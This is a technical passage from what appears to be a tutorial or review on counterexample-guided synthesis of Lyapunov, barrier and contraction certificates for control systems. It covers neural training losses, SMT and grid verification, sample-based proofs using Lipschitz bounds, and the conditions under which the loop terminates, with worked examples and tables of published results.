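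A margin can close the gap, as γ = 0.002 did in the earlier example. With h = 0.1, a margin below about 0.00115 would be too small, because the trace from (1, 1) would still allow some values of c below 1. But a larger margin can also exclude valid values. With γ = 0.002, the traces from all starting states together require c ≥ 1.017, which excludes the valid values between 1 and 1.017. This is harmless here, but if the template contains only a narrow range of certificates, the linear program may have no solution.

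The most direct fix is to add the Lie-derivative condition at x* as well as the trace. At (1, 1) the condition is −2(1 − 2 + c) < 0, or c > 1. This constraint is linear in c and doesn't depend on a time step, and no further counterexamples are needed after the first.

If the solver returns a less extreme state, such as (1.04, 1), the condition is only c > 0.9984. This still removes the failed candidate, but a learner that stays close to the boundary could then propose a long series of candidates that each have a genuine counterexample. Moving x* to the worst violation before adding the condition avoids that in this example. The extra constraint requires the formula for f, which is already part of the SMT query.

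## Training neural certificates and controllers on counterexamples

Once the loop adds the condition at x* to a linear program, no later candidate can violate it. This guarantee doesn't hold when the candidate V is a neural network, because the network's weights sit inside tanh functions. The conditions at a sampled state are therefore not linear in the weights, and no standard solver reliably finds weights that meet them all. The learner instead uses gradient descent to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly V violates its conditions at the samples. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A counterexample adds one more term to the loss, but a later candidate can still violate the condition at that state.

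### A penalty instead of a constraint

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, use a loss that later methods adapt. For N sampled states xᵢ it is

loss = (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V'(xᵢ))] + V(0)²

The first term penalises samples where V is negative, the second those where V rises along the motion, and the last a nonzero V at the target. Every Lyapunov function has zero loss, but so does the function that is zero everywhere, so many later losses add a margin.

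Gradient descent can take many steps to correct a violation that a linear program rules out with one constraint. For the two-state system x₁' = −x₁ + 2x₂, x₂' = −x₂ with V = x₁² + cx₂², V' at the counterexample (1, 1) is 2(1 − c), so the linear program adds the constraint c > 1. If the loss is averaged over 500 samples and the other 499 satisfy their conditions, the counterexample contributes 2(1 − c)/500. The slope of this term is −0.004, so with a learning rate of 0.01 each step raises c by 0.00004, and moving c from 0.9 to 1 takes 2,500 steps.

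Another term in the loss can also outweigh the counterexample. Suppose the loss includes the term 0.005c, which mildly favors small coefficients. This term pushes c down harder than the counterexample pushes it up, so c falls until other samples start to violate the condition, and it settles below 1. When training ends, V still fails at the counterexample, even though the counterexample is among the samples. In a linear program, the same preference could only select among values of c that satisfy the constraint.

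This is another reason to add points around each counterexample, as Peruffo and colleagues do. Two violated samples near (1, 1) have a combined slope of about −0.008, enough to outweigh the preference.

If a linear program has no solution, the template contains no certificate that meets the margin. Gradient descent also can't rule out a certificate in this way, because a loss that stays above zero may only mean that training needs more steps or a different starting point.

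### Neural Lyapunov Control

Chang and colleagues trained V, a two-layer tanh network, together with a controller that was almost always linear. V could start from random weights, but they found it hard to learn a good controller that way, so they started the controller as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal controller for the system's linear approximation near the target. After each round of training, they used dReal to search for a state outside a small ball around the target where V ≤ 0 or V' ≥ 0, and added the states it returned to the samples.

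The table gives their times, presumably in seconds.

| System | State variables | Training | Solver | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 430 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 610 |
| Ducted fan (hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 3,000 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 4,000 |

Training took at least 93 per cent of the time on every system, whereas checking took most of the time in many of the loops with simpler learners. For the pendulum, the proof covered every state within a distance of 6 from the target, while a sum-of-squares method certified only an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2.

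These results were influential, but Chang and colleagues do not report how often a run succeeded. They also relaxed the conditions slightly for the ducted fan and the balancing robot to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

The path-following result has a more serious fault, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found in the published code. A vehicle on a circular path has to keep its wheels turned, but the code used a controller whose output is always zero at the target state. The vehicle therefore cannot stay at the target, and a proof that it converges there is void. The solver could not reveal this, because its query left out the ball around the target and never tested whether the system is at rest there. Li and colleagues avoid the fault by building the correct command into the controller. If u* is the command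 needed at the target x*, N is a network and c is the largest allowed command, they use

u(x) = c·tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c))

which equals u* at x* for any weights.

### How training can dodge the barrier condition

Peruffo and colleagues began with much the same loss for a barrier certificate as Zhao and colleagues. It has one term each for the initial states, the unsafe states and the boundary B = 0. The boundary term covers a band of states where |B| ≤ β, because a random sample almost never lies exactly on the boundary.

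The first two terms of this loss vanish once B has the right sign at every sample, so training stopped with values that were barely correct, and the solver easily found violations between the samples. Peruffo and colleagues therefore added a small reward for values further from zero on the correct side, and capped it so that training would not improve one condition at the expense of the others.

Training also reduced the loss by emptying the band. If no sample has a value of B near zero, the third term penalises nothing, whatever B does at the boundary. Making B steeper can empty the band. For the one-neuron system's barrier B = x² − 6.25 and β = 0.1, the band around x = 2.5 is about 0.04 wide, and multiplying B by ten shrinks it to 0.004 without improving the barrier. Peruffo and colleagues saw this behaviour for every β they tried. They fixed it by rewarding samples in the band where B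 decreases and dropping the penalty for those where it rises, so that training can lower the loss by bringing samples into the band. In the experiments the band had no upper limit, so the reward applied wherever B was above −0.1.

With these changes, the loop found a barrier for all eight benchmarks, and did so consistently over 100 runs of each. Training took 9 to 96 seconds. The solver took less than 2 seconds in total on six of the benchmarks, 16 seconds on a system that switches between two sets of dynamics, and 75 seconds on a system with eight state variables. The eight-variable result is less impressive than the dimension suggests, because the network had two neurons with first-degree activations, so B was a linear function plus a constant.

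Peruffo and colleagues attribute much of their speed to starting with few samples and adding counterexamples. For an obstacle-avoidance model, an earlier method that trained on uniformly sampled states needed about 2.1 million samples and 3,165 seconds of training, while theirs needed 500 samples and 20 seconds. But their first candidate for that model was valid, so the loop never used a counterexample. The shorter training time must have come from the smaller sample set, the loss or the network.

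### Fossil 2.0

*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) turned this work into a general tool. It handles stability, safety and combinations such as reaching a goal set while avoiding an unsafe one. Each certificate must satisfy a list of inequalities on C(x) or its Lie derivative, each over some set of states, so the tool can build a loss for any certificate from the same kind of term. It can also train a neural controller alongside the certificate.

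In principle the certificate's loss is enough to train the controller, because the Lie derivative depends on the controller's commands. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, which sets out the method, reports that this was not robust in practice when the system had to reach a target. The tool therefore adds a term that ignores the certificate:

(1/N) Σ xᵢ · f(xᵢ) / (|xᵢ||f(xᵢ)|)

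Each term in the sum is the cosine of the angle between the state and the direction of motion. It equals −1 when the system moves straight toward the target at zero.

This term can mislead training. The steered car has d' = s sin θ and θ' = −u, so the controller affects only the angle directly. Whenever the car is at an angle to the path, the term favours turning parallel to it, even if the car is on its way back to the path. When the car is parallel to the path, the cosine is zero for any turn. A controller that followed this term alone would straighten the car without bringing it back to the path, so the certificate's own loss has to provide the incentive to return.

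The framework paper reports 25 benchmarks, 12 of which include a controller. All but one have two or three state variables, and the other has eight. The loop succeeded in every run on 17 benchmarks and in 50 to 90 per cent of runs on the other eight. The lowest rate was for a region-of-attraction problem with two state variables, and the rate for the system with eight state variables was 70 per cent. Average times for successful runs ranged from 0.16 to 52 seconds, but individual runs varied widely. One problem with three state variables and three control inputs took from 1.2 to 288 seconds.

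### Repairing the controller instead of the certificate

When the controller can change too, the Lie derivative becomes

V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f_p(x, k(x))

where f_p is the plant and both V and the controller k contain unknowns. These unknowns multiply one another, so even a quadratic V and a linear controller no longer give a linear program. Chang and colleagues note that this kept earlier polynomial methods from learning an explicit controller and a Lyapunov function together. Gradient descent needs only the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, so it can adjust both at once.

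A counterexample can be removed by changing the certificate V or the controller, but sometimes only one of these works. Consider the one-neuron system x' = x − a tanh(x) with V = x². For a = 3, the state x = 3 is a counterexample, with V' of about +0.09. Changing V cannot help on a domain that includes this state, because the system has an equilibrium at about x = 2.985, where V' is zero for every V. Raising a to 3.1 lowers V' at x = 3 to about −0.5.

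In other cases only V can be the problem. If ∇V is zero at a point other than the target, V' is zero there for any controller. A neural V can easily have such points, at a local minimum or a saddle. *PolarNet* (2026) rules them out with a network whose only critical point is the target.

Often both repairs are possible, and gradient descent takes whichever lowers the loss faster. This is how a proof can bend the controller. For the car with u = tanh(5d + 7θ), the candidate V = d² + 2dθ + 10θ² failed at d = −1.5, θ = 0.5. The car is to the right of the path there, pointing back towards it, and the controller turns it further that way with u close to −1. Since

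V' = −0.96 − 7u

at this state, training can remove the violation by raising u above −0.14. The car then almost stops turning and returns to the path more slowly. The original controller was safe, as the certificate with 1.8 in place of 10 proved. Training would have changed a good controller to suit a bad candidate.

The loss doesn't penalize this unless the engineer adds a term for it. For example, the first controller that Zhao and colleagues verified for the car was safe but far from the path. Edwards and colleagues suggest adding a term for large control inputs, but note that such terms are soft constraints, which the trained controller may not follow exactly.

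The solver verifies the final controller and certificate together, with their weights frozen. The proof does not cover the initial controller, and it becomes invalid if either network is trained further. An engineer who tested the initial controller would have to test the final one for everything the certificate does not cover, such as comfort or energy use.

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses a mixed-integer verifier that returns the worst violation, and compares two ways of updating both networks. One adds the counterexamples to a growing training set. The other treats the search as a min-max problem and lowers the largest violation directly, which gives the worst counterexample more weight. In the earlier example, the counterexample at (1, 1) would have a slope of −2 instead of −0.004, because its violation is no longer averaged with others. However, a step that repairs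 the worst state may create violations elsewhere, which the next check has to find.

### Why the starting point matters

Li and colleagues argue that counterexamples can only refine a controller and certificate that already nearly work. Their method therefore has two stages, and the first uses simulation to get close. It trains V towards a function studied by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov,

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ |x(t)|ᵖ dt)

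where the integral runs along the trace that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. If the trace settles quickly enough at the target, the integral is finite and W is less than 1. If the trace never settles, the integral is infinite and W is 1. The states with W < 1 are therefore the region of attraction, whereas the level set of an ordinary Lyapunov function may cover only part of it.

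Simulating every trace until it settles would be slow, so Li and colleagues simulate only a few hundredths of a second and use the network's current value at the end of that piece in place of the remaining integral. They draw half of the samples from inside the current estimate of the region and half from outside, because random sampling would rarely land inside. For a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the training domain. The domain starts small and grows to include the furthest states visited by traces that settle.

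In the second stage, a gradient-based search looks for states where V fails to decrease, and training removes these violations while keeping the shape of V roughly fixed. α,β-CROWN then attempts the proof. The table shows the results on the cart-pole, which has four state variables, with parts of the method left out.

| Training | Sampled traces settle | Search finds no violation | Proof succeeds |
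|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, random samples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on counterexamples alone did not even produce a working controller. Li and colleagues explain that counterexamples accumulate because training cannot easily eliminate them without a good start. The first stage alone produced controllers that worked in every simulated test, but none of them passed the search for violations. The pattern was the same for a drone model with six state variables, except that the full method had no complete proof of stability.

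Training on counterexamples can still succeed from starting points other than the one tested in the ablation. An earlier discrete-time method that starts from an LQR or similar controller also verified the cart-pole in every run, but its certified region had a volume of about 0.02, compared with 306 for the two-stage method. Training that starts from a conventional controller tends to produce a result close to that controller.

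The larger regions take a lot of computation to prove. Verification took about 21 hours for the cart-pole, compared with 3 to 4 seconds for systems with two state variables. For a drone model with twelve state variables, longer searches often still found counterexamples after prolonged training. The evidence for that controller is that more than a million sampled traces converged.

*Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which deals with systems whose dynamics vary with a changing parameter, uses counterexamples in the first of its two stages. That stage ends when less than 1 per cent of the tested points are violations and the stored set of counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations. This is a sensible rule for moving on to the next stage, but it leaves violations that a proof would have to exclude.

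### Quadratic certificates as a baseline

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) confirm that training a controller and a Lyapunov function V jointly from random weights often fails. They train in three phases: the controller first imitates an LQR, then V adapts to that controller, and finally both train together. The verifier's counterexamples go into every later training batch, so other samples are less likely to crowd them out. Counterexamples from a gradient-based search, which takes less compute, enter a pool from which the learner draws at random.

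They compared several forms of V on two discrete-time systems with two state variables, with five runs each. A PLNet always lies between two multiples of |x|², so it is positive by construction. An input-convex network always curves upwards. The version in the table adds a small multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the state variables to keep V positive. The table gives the average number of verification rounds and the average area of the certified region.

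| Form of V | Pendulum: rounds | Pendulum: area | Path tracking: rounds | Path tracking: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1.0 | 324 | 1.0 | 56 |
| PLNet | 1.0 | 821 | 1.4 | 24 |
| Input-convex network | 5.4 | 256 | 3.4 | 13 |
| Plain ReLU network | 5.4 | 194 | 5.4 | 16 |

The quadratic function needed no counterexamples from the verifier on either system, took the least total time and certified the largest area for path tracking. Its V stayed fixed and only the controller trained, so fitting the controller to the certificate worked well here. The PLNet certified a larger region on the pendulum, which shows that a neural certificate can be worth the extra time. The plain network had more freedom than either but did worse on both time and certified area. These systems are small, but the results suggest trying a quadratic V before a neural one.

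### Valid certificates that training cannot improve

A run can also stall after training has found a valid certificate. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, analysed how this happens. The certificates are contraction metrics, which prove that neighbouring traces approach one another. A contraction metric assigns a positive definite matrix M(x) to each state, and the squared length of a small displacement v between two traces is vᵀM(x)v. This length shrinks at rate λ or faster if the matrix

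C(x) = M' + AᵀM + MA + 2λM

has no positive eigenvalue, where M' is the rate of change of M along the motion and A is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Let g(x) be the largest eigenvalue of C(x). The metric is valid if g ≤ 0 throughout the domain, so g has the same role as V' for a Lyapunov function.

The verifier in the main experiments checks g on a grid instead of using an SMT solver. Every state in the domain is within distance τ of a grid point, and g changes by at most L per unit of distance, so if g ≤ −Lτ at every grid point, then g ≤ 0 everywhere. A valid metric fails this test if g > −Lτ at some grid point. The verifier returns such points even though they are not true counterexamples, because the grid is too coarse there to complete the proof.

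The learner minimises the average of max(0, g(x) + γ) over the samples, where γ is the margin. Suppose γ is 0.05, the verifier requires g ≤ −0.2, and the largest value of g anywhere is −0.1. The metric is valid but the verifier rejects it, and the loss is zero at every state in the domain. Adding the verifier's counterexamples to the samples therefore leaves both the loss and its gradient at zero, so the weights never change again unless the optimiser still has momentum from earlier steps. Preciado proves that this can happen whenever γ is smaller than Lτ and the metric's values fall in the gap between them.

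This differs from the stall that trace constraints can cause, where an invalid candidate passes because V rises between recorded points. Here the candidate is valid, and more samples cannot help. False alarms from dReal's tolerance can have a similar effect, because a loss without a margin produces no correction at those false counterexamples.

### Chasing the margin

Tying the margin to the verifier's requirement can also fail. After each rejection, Preciado's algorithm sets γ to at least 1.3 times the current Lτ, but multiplying M by a constant multiplies both g and L by that constant. The metric from the last example has a largest g of −0.1 and Lτ = 0.2, and the new margin is 0.26. The learner can meet it by multiplying M by 2.6, which lowers the largest g to −0.26 but raises Lτ to 0.52. The next margin is 0.676, which another factor of 2.6 meets. If the learner keeps doing this, L grows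 without limit and the verifier rejects every candidate, even though each one is valid and satisfies its training requirement.

Preciado proves that such an endless sequence exists if the family of candidates contains every enlarged copy of the metric, but does not prove that an optimiser would follow it. The family in the main experiments generally does not contain every enlarged copy, because it adds a fixed multiple of the identity matrix to every metric, and gradient descent did not follow such a sequence in those experiments.

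Dividing g by the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, fixes the scaling problem. The result stays the same when M is multiplied by a constant, so the learner can make progress only by changing the metric's shape. With a solver whose tolerance δ is fixed, however, scaling would help. If the largest value of V' is −0.004 and δ is 0.01, multiplying V by ten lowers that value to −0.04, which is below −δ.

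### A termination result with strong assumptions

Preciado also gives conditions under which the loop must end with a certificate:

- The grid is fixed, and one bound on L covers every candidate in the family.
- The margin is at least that bound times τ.
- Some candidate meets the margin at every state that could become a sample.
- The learner always finds a candidate that meets the margin at all current samples.
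- Each rejection returns at least one grid point that truly violates the verifier's requirement.

Any grid point that is already a sample meets the margin and therefore the verifier's requirement, so each rejection must return a grid point that is not yet a sample. The loop ends when no such points remain, if not before.

The finest grid in the main polynomial experiments has 2,001 points on each of two axes, so this limit is about four million rounds. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because gradient descent with a fixed number of steps may stop while some samples still violate the margin. *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* can prove convergence for polynomial candidates because its learner works with convex sets of coefficients.

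### What the remedies achieved

The main experiments used a polynomial system with two state variables and 20 random starts per setting. Each run could retrain up to 12 times. "Scaled" means the learner and the verifier both used g divided by the trace of M.

| Points per axis | Test | Margin | Certified runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | Scaled | Fixed | 1 |
| 121 | Scaled | Tied to the verifier | 0 |
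| 2,001 | Unscaled | Fixed | 20 |
| 2,001 | Unscaled | Tied to the verifier | 20 |
| 2,001 | Scaled | Fixed | 20 |
| 2,001 | Scaled | Tied to the verifier | 19 |

On the coarse grid, training with a fixed margin stalled in 19 runs, as the analysis predicts. When the margin was tied to the verifier, training diverged instead. The required margin grew faster than the learner could improve the metric, and L rose by a factor of up to 9.9 million. Scaling was already in use, so the growth came from changes in the metric's shape.

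On the fine grid, neither remedy increased the number of certified runs. Preciado acknowledges this and presents the remedies as safeguards against particular failures, without claiming that they improve results in general. The comparison could show little benefit anyway, because the simplest setting already succeeded every time. In the unscaled runs, the tied margin also never rose above the fixed one, so the two settings trained identically.

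With the same scaled test and fixed margin, the finer grid raised the number of certified runs from 1 to 20. When a run stalls at zero loss, it makes sense to keep the candidate and check it more precisely before training again. But a uniform grid soon becomes too large for this as state variables are added. Preciado estimates that four variables would need about 240 billion points. Splitting the domain only where necessary is faster, taking about 0.1 seconds or less on three metrics from the experiments, compared with about 3 seconds for the grid.

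Preciado also tested whether returning points to the learner helps. The system was a model of two connected power generators, and the metric was a network with six tanh neurons. One learner received the points where verification failed, and the other trained only on its initial samples, with the same loss. On the smallest of three domains, both learners produced certified metrics in all 20 runs, but a constant matrix chosen by hand also passed verification. On the two larger domains, neither learner produced a certified metric. Rechecking the final candidates with eight times the verification budget added two certificates on the middle domain, both from the learner that had received the points. Preciado considers this difference too small to establish a general advantage.

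## When the system can only be simulated

Nearly every check so far has needed the formula for f, but for many systems nobody has one. *DryVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) describes real control models as a mix of simulation code, differential equations, block diagrams and hand-made lookup tables. An engineer can run such a model but can't write it into a solver's query. The learner doesn't need the formula, because its constraints use f only at sampled states. The verifier also has to cover the states in between, so it needs a limit on how much f can change between states.

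A Lipschitz bound supplies this limit. It is a number L such that, for any two states x and s in the domain,

|f(x) − f(s)| ≤ L|x − s|

Hsieh and colleagues assume that the engineer can supply L and that a simulator returns f(s) for any state s. They build a complete loop from L and the simulator.

### From one sample to its surroundings

Suppose the simulator has returned f(s). At another state x the value of f is unknown, but V is the learner's own function, so its gradient is available everywhere. Splitting f(x) into f(s) and the difference between them gives

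V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(s) + ∇V(x) · (f(x) − f(s))

The first term contains only known quantities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second is at most |∇V(x)| times |f(x) − f(s)|, which is itself at most L|x − s|. Therefore

V'(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · f(s) + |∇V(x)| L |x − s|

If the right side is negative, V decreases at x, although nobody has simulated the system there. This can happen only within a distance of |f(s)|/L from the sample, because the first term is never below −|∇V(x)||f(s)|. A sample therefore covers a smaller region where the system moves slowly or where L is large.

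For the one-neuron system x' = x − 3 tanh(x), the slope of f lies between −2 and 1, so L = 2. At s = 1 the simulator returns −1.285, which proves that V = x² decreases at every state within 0.64 of 1. At s = 2 it returns −0.892, which proves that V decreases within 0.446 of 2. The two ranges overlap, so V decreases everywhere between 1 and 2.

### Triangles between the samples

With two state variables, Hsieh and colleagues join the sampled states into a mesh of triangles (intervals with one variable, tetrahedra with three). Each corner of a triangle gives its own upper bound on V'. The solver looks for a state in the triangle where none of these bounds is negative. If it returns "unsat", at least one bound is negative at every state in the triangle, so V decreases there. If every triangle passes, V decreases throughout the domain, which again excludes a small ball around the target.

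The query contains the gradient of V, the bound L and the sampled values, but not the controller, so its length doesn't depend on the number of neurons in the network. The amount of computation grows with the number of triangles, since each needs its own query. These queries are independent, so the loop runs them in parallel.

### Two reasons for a failed check

A triangle can fail because V is invalid or because the samples are too far apart. The solver returns a state x*, and one simulation there gives the true f(x*) and hence the true V'(x*). If V'(x*) is zero or positive, x* is a counterexample and the learner has to propose a new candidate. If it is negative, the loop keeps the candidate and adds x* to the mesh as a new corner.

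Suppose the samples for the one-neuron system are at 1, 2 and 2.9. The sample at 2 covers states up to 2.446, and the one at 2.9 covers states only down to 2.859, so the check fails between those two values. The solver might return 2.6, where V' is −1.9. V decreases there, so this state doesn't refute the candidate, and adding it as a sample covers most of the gap. One more sample, at 2.8, completes the proof. If the domain had reached 3, where V rises, a simulation there would have refuted the candidate.

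V may still rise elsewhere in the triangle even if V' is negative at x*, so the smaller triangles around x* need their own checks.

This example needed five samples between 1 and 2.9. Evenly spaced samples would take 14, because the close spacing needed near 2.9 would have to be used everywhere. Hsieh and colleagues also allow a smaller L on part of the domain. The slope of f stays below 1 between 2 and 2.9, so with L = 1 there, the samples at 2 and 2.9 are enough for that interval.

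For any valid V, a fine enough mesh exists. Suppose V' is at most −β throughout the domain, for some positive β, and |∇V| is at most G. If every state lies within a distance r of a corner of its triangle, the upper bound is at most −β + 2GLr, which is negative once r is below β/(2GL). But β is unknown in advance, so the loop stops if a triangle smaller than a preset size still fails. It also has a separate limit on the number of candidates.

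### Hundreds of samples instead of millions

Hsieh and colleagues tested the loop on four systems, each with two state variables, using quadratic candidates. One system, the Van der Pol oscillator, has no controller, and another uses the Stanley controller, a conventional steering law for cars. The other two have neural controllers from *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022).

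| System | L | Samples | Triangles | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 4.6 | 488 | 954 | 1.6 | Proof |
| Stanley controller | 3.3 | 829 | 1,621 | 7.8 | Proof |
| Neural path follower | 62 | 9,825 | 19,628 | 25 | Proof |
| Neural pendulum controller | 12,752 | 78,182 | 156,342 | 55 | No proof |

For the Van der Pol oscillator, Zhou and colleagues had used 9 million evenly spaced samples. Uneven spacing explains only part of the saving. The triangles in the new mesh are between 0.0225 and 0.578 across. A uniform mesh of the smallest triangles would take about 23,000 samples, which is roughly 50 times as many as the loop used but far fewer than 9 million.

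Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each method approximates. Zhou and colleagues first train a network to approximate f and then verify V on the network. Their error bound must include the network's error at the samples and how fast the network varies between them. In their pendulum experiment, the network's Lipschitz bound was 634, against 33 for the plant. Hsieh and colleagues bound V' directly from the samples and avoid both terms.

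### A controller too steep for the mesh

The pendulum run ended because triangles less than 0.00009 across still failed. Hsieh and colleagues then gave the candidate V and the system's equations to dReal, which confirmed that V was a valid certificate, although the loop could not prove this from samples.

The controller is the source of the trouble. It is a single saturating neuron,

u = 20 tanh(−23.3θ − 5.27θ')

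where θ is the angle from upright and θ' its rate of change. The angular acceleration contains u divided by 0.0375, the pendulum's moment of inertia. Near the line where the two terms inside tanh cancel, a small change in angle therefore changes the acceleration by up to 20 × 23.3/0.0375, or about 12,400 times as much. Away from that line the command levels off at −20 or 20 and hardly varies.

On the line, at an angle of 0.1, the state changes at a rate of about 3.2. A sample there covers a distance of at most 3.2/12,752, or 0.00025, and less if the motion doesn't point straight down the slope of V. For this method, the steepness of a network matters far more than its size. Training a controller only for good performance doesn't prevent such steepness, and a steep controller can still be stable.

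### Larger domains and more state variables

A second set of tests used eight polynomial systems without controllers. The domain contained all states whose distance from the target was between 0.1 and an outer radius. The table gives the number of samples, which Hsieh and colleagues capped at 500,000.

| System | State variables | Radius 1 | Radius 5 | Radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 53 | 620 | 3,579 |
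| B | 2 | 96 | 116,843 | Over 500,000 |
| C | 2 | 308 | 1,183 | 3,133 |
| D | 2 | 1,111 | 92,708 | Over 500,000 |
| E | 2 | 2,407 | 2,664 | 2,762 |
| F | 3 | 1,007 | 2,776 | 37,675 |
| G | 3 | 2,589 | 44,415 | Over 4 hours |
| H | 3 | Over 500,000 | Over 500,000 | Over 500,000 |

The loop produced a proof for seven systems at radii 1 and 5, but for only four at radius 10. Polynomials get steeper further out, and for system D the bound L rises from 7.4 to 3,577 and then to 57,063. System E shows that a larger domain need not take much computation, presumably because the system also moves faster further out, so each sample covers a larger region.

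A third state variable increases computation because the domain takes more samples to fill and each sample produces about six tetrahedra instead of two triangles. System F took 8 seconds at radius 1 and 47 minutes at radius 10, where the mesh had 243,765 pieces. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) presents a related method in which the required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

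The search for V rarely prevented a proof. In many runs the first candidate was already valid, based on only 16 samples with two state variables or 56 with three. In these tests, even the runs that ended without a proof had a valid final candidate, which dReal confirmed from the equations.

Safety proofs built from samples have the same drawbacks. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) also builds a mesh from samples, but its barrier is linear on each triangle. The method tightens the barrier condition at every corner by the product of the barrier's largest slope, L and the triangle's longest side. This ensures that the original condition holds throughout the triangle, so the barrier can be found by solving a series of convex optimisation problems, without an SMT solver. The examples have two state variables. According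 to the paper, the standard way of building the mesh becomes difficult beyond six, although newer algorithms reach 17.

### Where L comes from

Hsieh and colleagues computed L from the partial derivatives of the known equations. Their experiments therefore show how many samples the loop needs once it has a correct L, but they don't include a system whose equations were actually unknown. An engineer who can compute L this way can usually also give the equations to the solver, which would have completed the proof for the pendulum.

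The method is more useful when the controller is known and the plant is not. Suppose the controller's output has a Lipschitz bound L_k, which its weights determine, and physical limits give a bound L_p for the plant. The closed loop then satisfies

L ≤ L_p √(1 + L_k²)

For the pendulum, L_p is 33.2 and L_k is about 478, so this gives an L of about 15,900, a quarter more than the value from the full equations. A bound that is too large keeps the proof sound but requires more samples. Doubling L halves the distance each sample covers, which roughly quadruples the number needed with two state variables. A controller that jumps from one command to another generally has no finite L.

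The samples must also be accurate. A simulator that returns only traces gives the average of f over a time step instead of f(s). If the system's speed during the step is at most F, the two differ by at most LFh/2, and the upper bound on V' has to grow by |∇V(x)| times that amount. Measurements from a physical system add noise. Hsieh and colleagues also point out that setting a real system to an arbitrary state can be difficult, and that normal operation may never reach some of the states the loop needs to sample.

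### When L is only an estimate

Estimating L as the largest slope |f(x) − f(s)|/|x − s| among the samples never gives a value above the smallest valid bound, and can give one far below it. Suppose a system follows x' = −x except between 1.5 and 1.51, where a badly trained controller pushes the state outwards. There is a 72 per cent chance that 100 random samples between 0 and 3 all miss this range. The estimate of L is then 1, and with that value every interval passes the check for V = x². The loop reports a proof even though a state that starts at 2 never reaches the target.

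To push the state outwards inside the gap, f has to rise from −1.5 to above zero and fall back within 0.01, so a valid L is at least 300. With such an L, the intervals around the gap would fail the check until the loop sampled inside it. Underestimating L therefore does more harm than proposing a bad candidate, which the verifier rejects. The underestimate makes the verifier unsound, and nothing in the output shows the mistake.

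More careful estimates reduce the risk but do not remove it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method by Wood and Zhang that records the largest slope in each of many batches of samples, fits a distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's upper end as L. This estimate can exceed every observed slope, but it relies on the batches including samples close to the steepest region. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, notes that data cannot give an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant unless they include every point, and constructs a lower confidence bound instead.

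Statements about probability are still possible. In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), a worst-case bound on the chance that the estimate misses the true constant by more than a tolerance η has the form

3 exp(−Nκη^(2n−1))

for N uniform random samples of n variables, where κ depends on n. With η = 0.1, the power of η is 0.001 for two variables and 10⁻¹¹ for six, so the guarantee soon requires an impractical number of samples.

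Fan and colleagues accept a probabilistic guarantee for a similar quantity, the rate at which neighbouring traces separate. They found that 15 to 20 traces usually gave a bound that held for nearly all further simulations, and they state that their safety proofs are sound only if the learned bound is correct. Likewise, a proof from a loop that estimates L depends on an assumption that the solver has not checked.

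## When the loop is guaranteed to stop

The loop can run forever even when the equations are exact and the solver is always correct. Whether it stops depends largely on which candidate the learner picks from those consistent with its samples so far.

### An endless run

The two-state system x₁' = −x₁ + 2x₂, x₂' = −x₂ shows how this happens. The function V = x₁² + cx₂² is valid for every c above 1, but a sample at (r, 1) only requires c > 1 − (r − 1)². Suppose the learner always picks the smallest c that its samples allow, and the solver answers each failed candidate with the state (r, 1) where r > 1 and (r − 1)² = (1 − c)/2. This is a genuine counterexample because V' equals 1 − c there, which is positive, although V' is twice as large at (1, 1).

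If the first candidate is c = 0.5, the solver returns (1.5, 1), and the new constraint raises c to 0.75. The next counterexample, near (1.35, 1), raises it to 0.875, and the one after that to 0.9375. Each iteration halves the distance to 1, so c never passes 1. Every counterexample here excludes its candidate, unlike in the stalls that finite time steps cause. In ordinary computer arithmetic, c would round to exactly 1 after about 50 iterations, and V would still fail because V' is zero at (1, 1).

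A margin ends this run. If the learner requires V' ≤ −0.01|x|² at its samples, a sample at (r, 1) gives

c ≥ 1 − (r − 1)² + 0.005(r² + 1)

Starting from 0.5 again, c takes the values 0.766, 0.897, 0.961, 0.992 and 1.007. The fifth counterexample therefore produces a valid candidate, which the solver accepts because it checks only that V' is negative. If the solver also checked the margin, the limit would move from 1 to about 1.010, and c could approach that value forever.

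Choosing the middle of the remaining interval is even faster. If c is at most 10, the first counterexample leaves the values from 0.75 to 10. The middle value, 5.375, is valid.

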